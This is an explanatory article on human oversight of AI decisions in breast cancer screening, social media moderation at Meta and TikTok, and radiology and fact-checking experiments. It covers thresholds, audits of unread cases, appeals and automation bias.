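The same women appear in every row, so the table separates effects that MASAI combined. Replacing second readers saved work but found no extra cancers. The panel found all 11 extra cancers after reviewing 1,345 scans and recalling 55 women. In four of the 11 cases, the two original readers had disagreed or asked for another opinion, and a third person had looked at the scan and decided not to recall the woman.

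The savings in the last two rows assume that one person does the panel's work. Two or three people actually did it, which reduces the 31% saving in the last row to 25% or 19%. The software also could not read 1,260 scans that fell outside its intended use. A programme would have to send such scans to people, so the saving across all women would be smaller still.

A simulation cannot show how radiologists would behave if they knew that software was the only other reader. The study also has no three-year follow-up yet, so "same" in the table means the same cancers that double reading found. A cancer that both readers and the AI missed does not appear in any row. Some authors worked for the AI's supplier, but the researchers from the NHS and the University of Aberdeen did the analysis in a workspace that the supplier could not access.

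### Moving the threshold

Radiologists spend nearly all of their screening time on healthy women, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, which is a good reason to leave some scans unread. How many scans a programme can safely leave unread depends on where it sets the threshold.

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer. Reading every scan twice takes 200,000 readings. The programme then stops reading the scans that the AI scores lowest, and two radiologists still read each of the rest. The cancer counts in this table are invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which most cancers get high scores.

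| Scans nobody reads | Readings saved | Cancers no person sees |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 2 |
| 60,000 | 120,000 | 12 |
| 80,000 | 160,000 | 48 |
| 90,000 | 180,000 | 90 |

Each increase in the threshold leaves more cancers unread per reading saved than the one before. Raising it from 30,000 unread scans to 60,000 leaves one more cancer unread for every 6,000 readings saved. Going from 60,000 to 80,000 leaves one more for every 1,100 or so, and going from 80,000 to 90,000 leaves one more for every 480. A programme that looks only at the totals could easily raise the threshold too far, because even at 90,000 unread scans, the model still passes 85% of the cancers on to radiologists.

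A rule like MASAI's avoids the problem because at least one radiologist reads every scan. If one radiologist reads each of the 90,000 lower-scoring scans and two read each of the other 10,000, the programme needs 110,000 readings, which is 90,000 fewer than if two radiologists read every scan. But the 90 cancers among the lower-scoring scans get only one reader. The programme could also combine the approaches. If nobody reads the lowest-scoring 60,000 scans, one person reads each of the next 30,000 and two people read each of the top 10,000, it needs only 50,000 readings, but 12 cancers are in scans that nobody reads.

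Radiologists would have missed some of those 12 anyway, so not all of them count as a loss. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme found only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

Real results with thresholds in this range are fairly encouraging. In PRAIM, 45 of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found were on scans tagged normal, or about 9 in 600. By PRAIM's calculation, if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. These scans made up 59% of the AI group's total, but radiologists read them faster than the others, so skipping them would have saved about 46% of the reading time, going by the group's averages.

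A Spanish study of 31,301 women more directly tested leaving some scans unread by radiologists. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% when they did not read low-risk scans and had AI support for the rest. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. As in MASAI, the AI support for the scans radiologists read could hide a drop in detection among the unread ones.

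In a Swedish simulation without that help, leaving out roughly half of 14,772 scans lowered detection from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000, a loss of about 6 cancers out of 127, according to figures that Sossavi and colleagues collected. Recalls fell from 3.6% to 2.8%. Across all the triage studies in their review, detection was about the same as with double reading, and recalls were 11% lower. However, only 2 of the 13 studies in the review were prospective.

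A threshold that works on old scans may give different results on new ones. In Aberdeen, the AI recommended recalling 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same centre. The supplier had advised recalibrating the AI first, but the team did not have time to do this and get the change approved. Google's system had a similar problem at 12 NHS sites, where the new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Radiologists notice the extra work if scores drift upwards, but if scores drift downwards, the worklist gets shorter and more cancers may fall below the threshold without anyone noticing.

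### Finding mistakes among unread scans

Researchers know about the 20 cancers in scans that the AI in PRAIM tagged as normal only because radiologists also read those scans. If nobody had read them, the screening records would have shown 154,891 normal results and no cancers. A programme usually learns that a woman has cancer from a biopsy, and she has a biopsy only if somebody recalls her. The override rate (the share of the model's outputs that reviewers change) would not reveal the missed cancers either, because reviewers can't change outputs they never see.

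The assumption that a person will see the model's mistakes doesn't hold for scans that the programme deliberately leaves unread. The programme can still find out how many cancers it is missing by waiting for them to be diagnosed later or by checking a sample of those scans.

Waiting means following up the screened women and counting interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. This shows what happened to real patients and can reveal cancers that both people and software missed. But it takes years, during which a bad threshold would keep misrouting scans. Somebody also has to review the earlier scans, as the English programme does.

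A random audit is faster. The programme gives radiologists a random sample of the scans it would otherwise leave unread. It should mix these scans in with ordinary work, unlabelled, because a radiologist who knows the software has cleared a scan may hurry through it.

Cancers among these scans are so rare that a small random sample would probably miss them. In the invented programme, 12 of the 60,000 unread scans contain cancer, or 1 in 5,000. A random sample of 1,000 would have only an 18% chance of including one of them. For a 95% chance, the sample would need about 15,000 scans, a quarter of those the programme had hoped not to read. The radiologist would still have to spot the cancer.

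Audits are much better at catching a serious failure. Suppose a new mammography machine distorts the model's scores, and cancers among the unread scans rise to 1 in 1,000. A sample of 3,000 would then have a 95% chance of including at least one cancer, and the programme could detect the problem within weeks instead of years. Sampling mostly from just below the threshold could find more cancers per reading, but the programme should still include some of the lowest-scoring scans, because the model could have scored a cancer far too low.

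## Dividing by stage: people as the appeal level in content moderation

Social media companies divide moderation by stage. A model decides first, and people see only the cases that are uncertain, severe or under appeal. As software makes more of the first decisions, appeals become the main way for wrongful removals to reach a person. This relies on users finding out that their posts were removed, which they usually do. By contrast, a woman whose scan no person read has no reason to complain, because her result looks like any other normal result.

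### From detection to appeal

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, posted a TikTok video to encourage critical thinking about misinformation. TikTok's automated systems flagged it for "violent and criminal behaviour", and TikTok took it down. The charity appealed and lost. According to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?*, TikTok cleared the mark against the account only after the charity completed a short quiz on the rules.

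A post can go through up to five stages. Software scans it, or a user reports it. If a model is confident that the post breaks a rule, the software removes it. If the model is unsure, the post joins a queue. A moderator then decides, and anyone who disagrees with the result can appeal.

Two thresholds determine how much of this work people do. Suppose a model scores posts from 0 to 100, and the software removes everything above 95 and leaves up everything below 40. Moderators review only the posts in between. If the platform comes to trust the model more, it can move the thresholds to 85 and 60, which leaves moderators fewer posts to review. The two changes carry different risks. If the software wrongly removes a post that scored 90, the author gets a notice and can object, but nobody is notified if it wrongly leaves up a post that scored 50.

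The order of the queue matters too, because moderators may never reach the end of it. Facebook used AI mainly to flag and remove blatant violations until 2020, when it also began using machine learning to rank the posts waiting for its roughly 15,000 moderators. Tech Brew's *Facebook Shifts Moderation Queue to Machine Learning Systems* lists the ranking criteria as spread, severity and the likelihood of a violation, and Meta still describes the same criteria.

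Suppose one post has an 80% chance of being spam and will get 500 views, and another has a 30% chance of being a violent threat and will get 50,000 views. Multiplying chance by views gives 400 for the first and 15,000 for the second, so the possible threat ranks higher even before the software allows for severity. A post in a closed group of 40 people would score only 40 even if it were certain to be a threat, and would need a very large severity bonus to get near the top.

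### Meta's move to language models

Meta was already relying more on AI to enforce its rules in May 2025, according to WYSU (2025). In March 2026, it announced a much bigger shift to more advanced AI, which it would use across its apps once the systems had consistently outperformed its existing methods. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools use large language models, and that Meta would rely less on outside firms such as Accenture to review posts. Meta said that in an early test, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also promised that people would keep a "key role" in the riskiest decisions, including appeals over disabled accounts.

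In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta planned for them to handle more than 90% of the work for some types of content by the end of the year. People still usually handled users' appeals, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. Some employees thought the change was going too fast, and one insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

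heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. A human decision on an appeal can therefore help the model with later posts as well as the one in dispute. If people decide fewer appeals, the model gets fewer new examples, which could become a problem as slang and jokes change.

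In July, the New York Times described people who had lost their accounts and could not get anyone at Meta to review the decision. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March for fraud and deception. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta never told them which post was the problem. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery in America, lost her accounts over alleged child abuse material after hackers took them over. Her attempts to recover them failed until the newspaper intervened.

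Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. It is unclear from this reply who, if anyone, read the appeals. Constantin describes the refusal of Hanson's appeal as automated, but a quick refusal without reasons would look the same to her if a hurried employee had written it.

In June, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, criticised how Meta handles disabled accounts. Board member Michael McConnell wrote that users often either cannot appeal or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable", according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

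In November, employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were moderating Meta's platforms. They said that the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts it should have left up. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to one employee, even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can help. Summaries of the Guardian's story differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré says some teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) describes cuts of half or two-thirds. Meta itself reported a smaller fall for the European Union, from about 7,700 moderators in March to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today (2026).

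The same bdnews24 story cites figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. But a group like this mostly learns about takedowns when people report them, so growing publicity could account for some of the increase.

These reports do not prove that Meta broke its March promise that people would have a key role in "how we make" certain decisions. The promise could mean that an employee reads every appeal against a disabled account, which is probably how Hanson would understand it. It could also mean that employees write the rules, check a sample and leave the individual appeals to software.

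### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta's main defence is that its newer systems enforce the rules better than people do. It says that in its latest tests these systems made 13% fewer enforcement mistakes and found 10% more real violations. If that is right, keeping more human reviewers for first decisions could leave users worse off.

Outsiders cannot judge the test because Meta has not disclosed how many posts it covered, which languages they were in, who decided the right answers or how often the human reviewers were wrong. If reviewers made 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, 13% fewer would be about 44. If they made 200, it would be 174. Meta also gave the same two percentages in June and November, although in November it called the tests the "latest".

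An average can also hide large differences. A model that is much better than people at spotting nudity but somewhat worse at judging insults in Swahili could easily be more accurate overall. Meta could therefore be right about the average while its employees are also right in their complaint that the systems did worst with nuance and with languages other than English.

Software also makes mistakes in a different pattern from people. A tired moderator may misjudge a few dozen posts, but a faulty model can make the same mistake on every similar post. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug briefly more than doubled false positives on its platforms in the last quarter of 2025. An average error rate from a quiet month would miss such an event, and appeals would surge just when review teams were busiest.

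### TikTok's smaller staff

TikTok had started cutting its moderation staff earlier. It reported 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report on the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%. The latest figure is 64 higher than the previous half-year's, according to Social Media Today (2026). In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London.

TikTok says that software already does 97% of its moderation. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, argues that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), she lists terrorism, child sexual exploitation and self-harm among the things she had to remove.

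The 97% figure is weak evidence against Ouazar's point because it is a share of the videos TikTok removed. If software removes 97 harmful videos and moderators remove another 3, the automated share is 97%. If the company then lays off most of the moderators and the rest find only 1, the share rises to about 99%, although two more harmful videos stay up. The share could also rise because the software improved and left less for people to find.

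### How many removals people reverse

TikTok's worldwide reports show that the human share of removals has shrunk quickly. IT-Online covered the figures for the end of 2025, IT-Online (2026) covered those for the following quarter, and allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) covered the latest figures.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Share automated | Videos restored | Restored as share of removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
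| October to December 2025 | 175.3 million | 87.0% | 8.4 million | 4.8% |
| January to March 2026 | 184.0 million | 96.7% | 8.8 million | 4.8% |
| April to June 2026 | 188.3 million | 97.4% | 6.3 million | 3.3% |

Removals that TikTok did not count as automated fell from about 23 million to 5 million in two quarters. Such a sudden fall may partly reflect a change in what TikTok counts as automated. In its EU report, TikTok uses a stricter description, removal without human review, which applied to 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026.

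TikTok (2026) has cited the low share of restored videos as evidence that its moderation is accurate. But TikTok restores a video only if somebody notices the mistake, which usually means the author appeals and the next reviewer agrees. Full Fact's video counts as a correct removal in these figures.

Platforms reverse a much larger share of the decisions that users challenge. According to the European Commission, users in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million.

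The 3% and 30% figures are consistent if most people never appeal. If TikTok also reverses 30% of appeals, users would have to appeal about 11% of removals for it to restore 3.3% of removed videos. Nobody has looked again at the other 89%. The overall error rate would be about 3% if all of those removals were correct, and 30% if they were wrong as often as the ones users appealed. The true rate is probably much closer to 3%, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. But some people who did nothing wrong also give up or never find the appeal button.

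Other accuracy figures can also mislead. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU were correct in the second half of 2025, which means 2.4% were wrong. Yet it restored 4.8% of removed videos worldwide in the last three months of that year. The two figures cover different places and periods, so they may not conflict, but someone who saw only the first would think TikTok made half as many mistakes as the second suggests.

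Meta measures mistaken removals as a share of everything people post. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and wrongly removed less than 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would be 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items posted. If the true figures were just below both limits, about one removal in ten would have been wrong.

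### Harmful posts that stay up

Appeals mostly correct wrongful removals, because a harmful post that stays up may draw no complaint. Viewers can report it only if they recognise the harm, and someone who believes a scam is unlikely to do that in time.

Platforms' own figures suggest that missed posts can far outnumber wrongful removals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects what eight platforms told the EU about their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules, and recall is another word for sensitivity. The last two columns of this table can be calculated from the first two.

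| Platform | Precision | Recall | Wrongly flagged, per 100 flagged | Missed, per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 4 | 89 |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 3 | 36 |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 2.4 | 6 |

For every 100 posts that Facebook's software flags, appeals could help the users who posted about 4 of them. The software misses another 89 posts that break the rules, and a person will see those only if someone reports them or another check catches them. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding, but that means little when so few posts break the rules.

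These figures are rough. To calculate recall, a platform must estimate how many bad posts it missed, and platforms may do this in very different ways. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so wide that the two numbers probably do not measure the same thing. Trujillo and colleagues also found problems in every platform's reporting.

A platform can reduce wrongful removals by removing fewer posts overall. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish government report, cites a study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, after changing its policies. If Meta stops removing borderline posts, it will make fewer of the mistakes that people appeal, but any extra harmful posts that stay up will not appear in the appeal figures.

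Reports from users do not always work either. Harrison Dupré's outlet, Futurism, found that Meta left up AI-generated videos of child abuse after users had reported them directly.

A platform has to search for mistakes that nobody complains about, much as a screening programme can audit a random sample of unread scans. Meta samples content to estimate how common violations are, but the results depend on the people who label the samples. Its estimate for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked. It plans to use AI in these measurements too. That would let it check more posts, but if the measuring model makes the same errors as the moderating model, both will pass the same harmful posts, so people would still need to label some of the samples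 independently.

### The European rule on complaints

The Digital Services Act lets platforms automate the first decision, but Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. TikTok may therefore remove a video in the EU without anyone watching it, but if the user who posted it complains, software alone cannot decide the complaint.

Hanson runs her business from Portugal, so the rule should protect her. If software alone rejected her appeal, Meta probably broke the rule. If an employee glanced at the software's recommendation and clicked "reject", it is less clear whether Meta did, because the Act does not specify how much an employee must do for a decision to count as supervised. A platform could have staff read every complaint from the beginning, or approve a model's recommendations in batches, and describe either as human supervision.

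Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an out-of-court body. The platform pays most of the cost but does not have to follow the decision. Appeals Centre Europe covers platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and accepts disputes about harmful posts left up as well as posts taken down, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The European Commission reports that such bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who pursue a dispute this far probably have stronger cases than most, so the platforms' overall error rate is likely to be much lower. But the platforms had already had a chance to correct most of these decisions, and there were very few disputes compared with the 165 million appeals to the platforms themselves.

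The right to human supervision also helps only people who manage to complain. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta does not give users adequate ways to report illegal content or challenge its decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If a confusing form makes users give up, Meta's staff could supervise every complaint the company receives and still not see those users' cases.

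## Deciding together: what happens when a reviewer sees the model's answer

A routing rule or a complaint can bring a model's mistake to a person, but the person still has to recognise it. Often the reviewer already knows the model's answer, because the software shows an alert on the scan or a probability next to it. A joint decision is one made by a reviewer who has seen the model's answer on the same case.

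A reviewer who sees the model's answer can give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and so let mistakes through. This is called automation bias. The opposite error, automation neglect, is giving the model's answers too little weight and so rejecting correct ones.

### When the model is wrong

Researchers have studied automation bias in mammography for more than twenty years. Older detection software marked suspicious areas of the image, and *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) cites a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues on what happens when the software is wrong. According to Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, such studies found that incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers they had found without help. In a study by Povyakalo and colleagues, the software raised sensitivity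 by 1.6 percentage points for the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating ones.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Roy and colleagues also describe, repeated the test with suggestions presented as coming from AI. The 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Good software would be wrong much less often, but the results cast doubt on whether experts reliably notice its errors.

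*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a much more accurate model. Eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and in 93 of those 120 the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis.

The AI still helped the pathologists a great deal. Only 12 of the 93 readings went from right to wrong, since in the other 81 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Another 477 readings went from wrong to right. But the pathologists did little to correct the AI. By these counts, they were right in about 91% of readings with its help, while the AI was right in about 98%. A hospital could therefore see that AI makes its pathologists more accurate and wrongly conclude that their review makes the AI safer.

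The strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists relied more on AI advice when they were short of time, although experience seemed to reduce this.

### What 227 radiologists did with the AI's predictions

A larger experiment found automation neglect instead. In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays. The researchers gave or withheld AI predictions of the probability of each condition, and did the same with the patient's clinical history, which included the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists worked with all four combinations.

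The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but could not use the clinical history, which the radiologists had. Access to information that the AI lacks is one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved.

For each condition, radiologists used a slider to show how likely they thought it was, then said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart. Some radiologists read the same X-rays with and without AI, so the researchers could see how the AI's predictions changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient.

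Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to read all 324 cases and counted a condition as present if their average estimate was above 50%. If the panel was wrong, a participant who gave the correct answer would be marked wrong. The main results held up when the researchers defined the correct answer in several other ways.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal reader who combined its predictions with a typical radiologist's own assessment would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing a prediction moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to it, but on average this did not make them more accurate, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

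Individual cases differed widely from the average. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a probability close to zero and worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also benefited when they had been unsure, but did worse when they had already been confident that a condition was absent.

In the experiment, seeing the model's answer made people less accurate on the cases the model was unsure about. This is a problem for services that send people those cases, as happens with moderation queues and many triage rules.

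### How much weight the AI gets

Agarwal and colleagues explain the results with an equation that uses odds. A probability of 90% is the same as odds of 9 to 1, and one of 50% is even odds. To combine two independent pieces of evidence, you multiply their odds, or add the logarithms of the odds, which are called log-odds. The equation is:

*F* = *b* × *A* + *d* × *R*

*R* is the radiologist's own log-odds that the patient has the condition, before seeing the AI's prediction. *A* is the AI's evidence, meaning the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if not. *F* is the radiologist's final log-odds. The weights *b* and *d* would both be 1 for someone who used all the information correctly. In this equation, automation bias means *b* is larger than *d*, and automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*.

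The researchers estimated that *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.87. If a radiologist starts with even odds and the AI's evidence favours the condition by 9 to 1, giving that evidence full weight should lead to a final probability of 90%. With a weight of 0.26, the odds are only 9 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 64%.

The difference can change a decision. If the radiologist had started at 20%, the same evidence should raise the probability to 69%, but with the estimated weights it would reach only about 35%.

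But automation neglect cannot explain why the AI made some readings worse. A radiologist who adjusts an assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, should still do at least as well as one who doesn't adjust it. The radiologists must have been making another mistake too.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's prediction and the radiologist's judgment are based on the same X-ray, so they are not independent. If both reflect the same shadow, the prediction partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists seem to have treated it as entirely new evidence, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect.

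The AI's answer can even push a radiologist in the wrong direction. In an invented example, 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a worrying shadow puts the probability at 60%. The AI's estimate is lower, at 40%, but that is still twice the usual rate, so it looks like a reason to worry more. The estimated weights would raise the radiologist's probability to about 65%.

But suppose the AI usually gives a probability of 70% for X-rays with a shadow like this one. Its 40% is then surprisingly low, perhaps because it has detected some detail that makes the shadow look harmless, so the radiologist should become less worried. In the experiment, when the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although they should have lowered them.

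The researchers grouped the readings by what happens to the AI's evidence when a radiologist ignores the overlap. They measured error as the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict. The average gap was 22 percentage points.

| If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence | Share of readings | Effect of seeing the AI on error |
|---|---|---|
| Looks weaker than it is | 24.7% | 11.1 points smaller |
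| Looks stronger than it is | 53.8% | 3.3 points larger |
| Points the wrong way | 21.5% | 4.3 points larger |

Multiplying each effect by its share gives a gain of 2.7 points in the first row and losses of 1.8 and 0.9 points in the other two. The gain and losses cancel almost exactly, so the AI seemed to have no effect on average.

Overlap is also a problem when the person and the AI are both wrong. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study in which AI advice sometimes matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour. The match reinforced the mistake, an effect called false confirmation. The AI's agreement can feel like a second opinion even if the same feature of the image misled both it and the reviewer. Time pressure weakened false confirmation in this study, so hurrying does not make every kind of bias worse.

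Alex Moehring, who worked on the radiology experiment, described two possible remedies to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. One is to train people to combine evidence better, which Moehring admits is hard. The other is to train AI to focus on what the person is not already looking at. An AI like that might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist.

### Giving each case to the AI or to a radiologist

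If people combine evidence badly, a hospital could avoid asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide X-rays between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. They assumed a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

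The best division depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to about half. Most of those should go to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. Missing a serious illness usually costs far more than $100, so a roughly even split is probably more realistic.

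The best division of work would be very different if radiologists combined the evidence perfectly. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would only agree with it. Radiologists would decide the rest with the AI's help. The case for having people and AI work separately therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence being hard to fix. The experiment doesn't settle whether they are, because the radiologists had instructions and 50 examples to learn from, not months of practice with feedback.

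The calculation has other limits. It considers one condition at a time, while a real X-ray can show several. Radiologists might also behave differently if they knew that only certain cases reached them. Few X-rays had AI predictions above 80%, so the results for those are uncertain. The researchers also leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI.

The type of AI support could also matter. Radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial found more cancers with AI support, which included marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist can look at a marked area and judge whether it is a tumour, but a probability of 40% gives them nothing to inspect.

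Another option is to show the AI's answer only when it is likely to help. In selective prediction, the model gives no answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this increased false negatives. People may take a missing answer as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Pranav Rajpurkar, another of the researchers on the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed separating the roles of AI and radiologists more generally. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three ways to do it:

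- **AI first**: the AI prepares the case, for example by collecting the relevant clinical history, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first**: the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation**: the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

A hospital could vary whether AI or doctors read scans first. For example, a trauma centre might have AI read chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors read them first when teaching trainees.

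The AI-first version fits the experiment's results well, since the clinical history was the information that made radiologists more accurate. But someone still has to notice if the AI omits an important detail from the history or puts a mistake in the report. With case allocation, a hospital would also need to audit the scans that nobody reads. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to run pilots and share the results openly.

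### Checking facts with and without AI

The radiologists might have had particular reasons to distrust AI, so it helps to compare them with people doing a very different task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked Americans online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the experiment in 2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers calibrated its probability estimates before showing them to participants.

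In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's probability for every statement. When that probability was 50%, the AI was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work and tested them on new participants.

| Who decides | Correct |
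|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, always seeing it | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The best arrangements used both people and AI, but almost all of the benefit came from choosing who decided each case. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. But if a service must have people make every decision, showing them the AI's probability is clearly better than hiding it.

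As in the radiology experiment, people did not follow the AI enough, but here the reason was that they trusted themselves far too much. Using a similar equation, the researchers estimated a weight of 0.8 for the AI's evidence, which was almost as much as it deserved, and 1.6 for the person's own. When the fact-checkers said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time.

Suppose true and false statements are equally common. A participant's own research suggests a 30% chance that a statement is true, while the AI's estimate is 80%. Weighing both correctly gives 63%, so the participant should answer "true". With the estimated weights, the result is 44%, and the participant answers "false".

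The remedies differ too. By the researchers' estimates, correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. Showing these participants how often they had been wrong would therefore probably work better than telling them to trust the AI more. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may be more open to advice but overrate themselves.

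In August 2026, the researchers recalculated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. With web access, it was right about 86.4% of the statements. If people saw its probability and made every decision, they would be right about only 83.0%. The best division would send people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7%, barely better than the AI alone. (The AI's true accuracy is probably higher, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.)

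These figures involved no new participants, so they assume that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. If that is right, a reviewer who improves a weak model's results can make a strong model's results worse while behaving the same way. Human review that helped when a service tested it a few years ago may no longer help.

### Radiologists who stopped disagreeing

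Experiments last for hours or weeks, while radiologists may work with the same software for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at eight American hospital sites. The sites introduced AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with an image of the suspicious area. For most radiologists, nearly all alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the AI acted mainly as a second check.

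Radiologists agreed with the AI in 97% of cases when it found no clot and in 84% when it found one. They rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. But individuals differed, with some rejecting about half of the positive findings and others accepting nearly all.

The fall could mean that the radiologists learned from later tests and treatment that the AI was usually right. They may have started with the same automation neglect as the 227 radiologists. Or they may have begun deferring to the AI without looking as carefully. The researchers add that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid liability for missed clots. The software's interface also improved during the study, which could have made its correct findings easier to verify.

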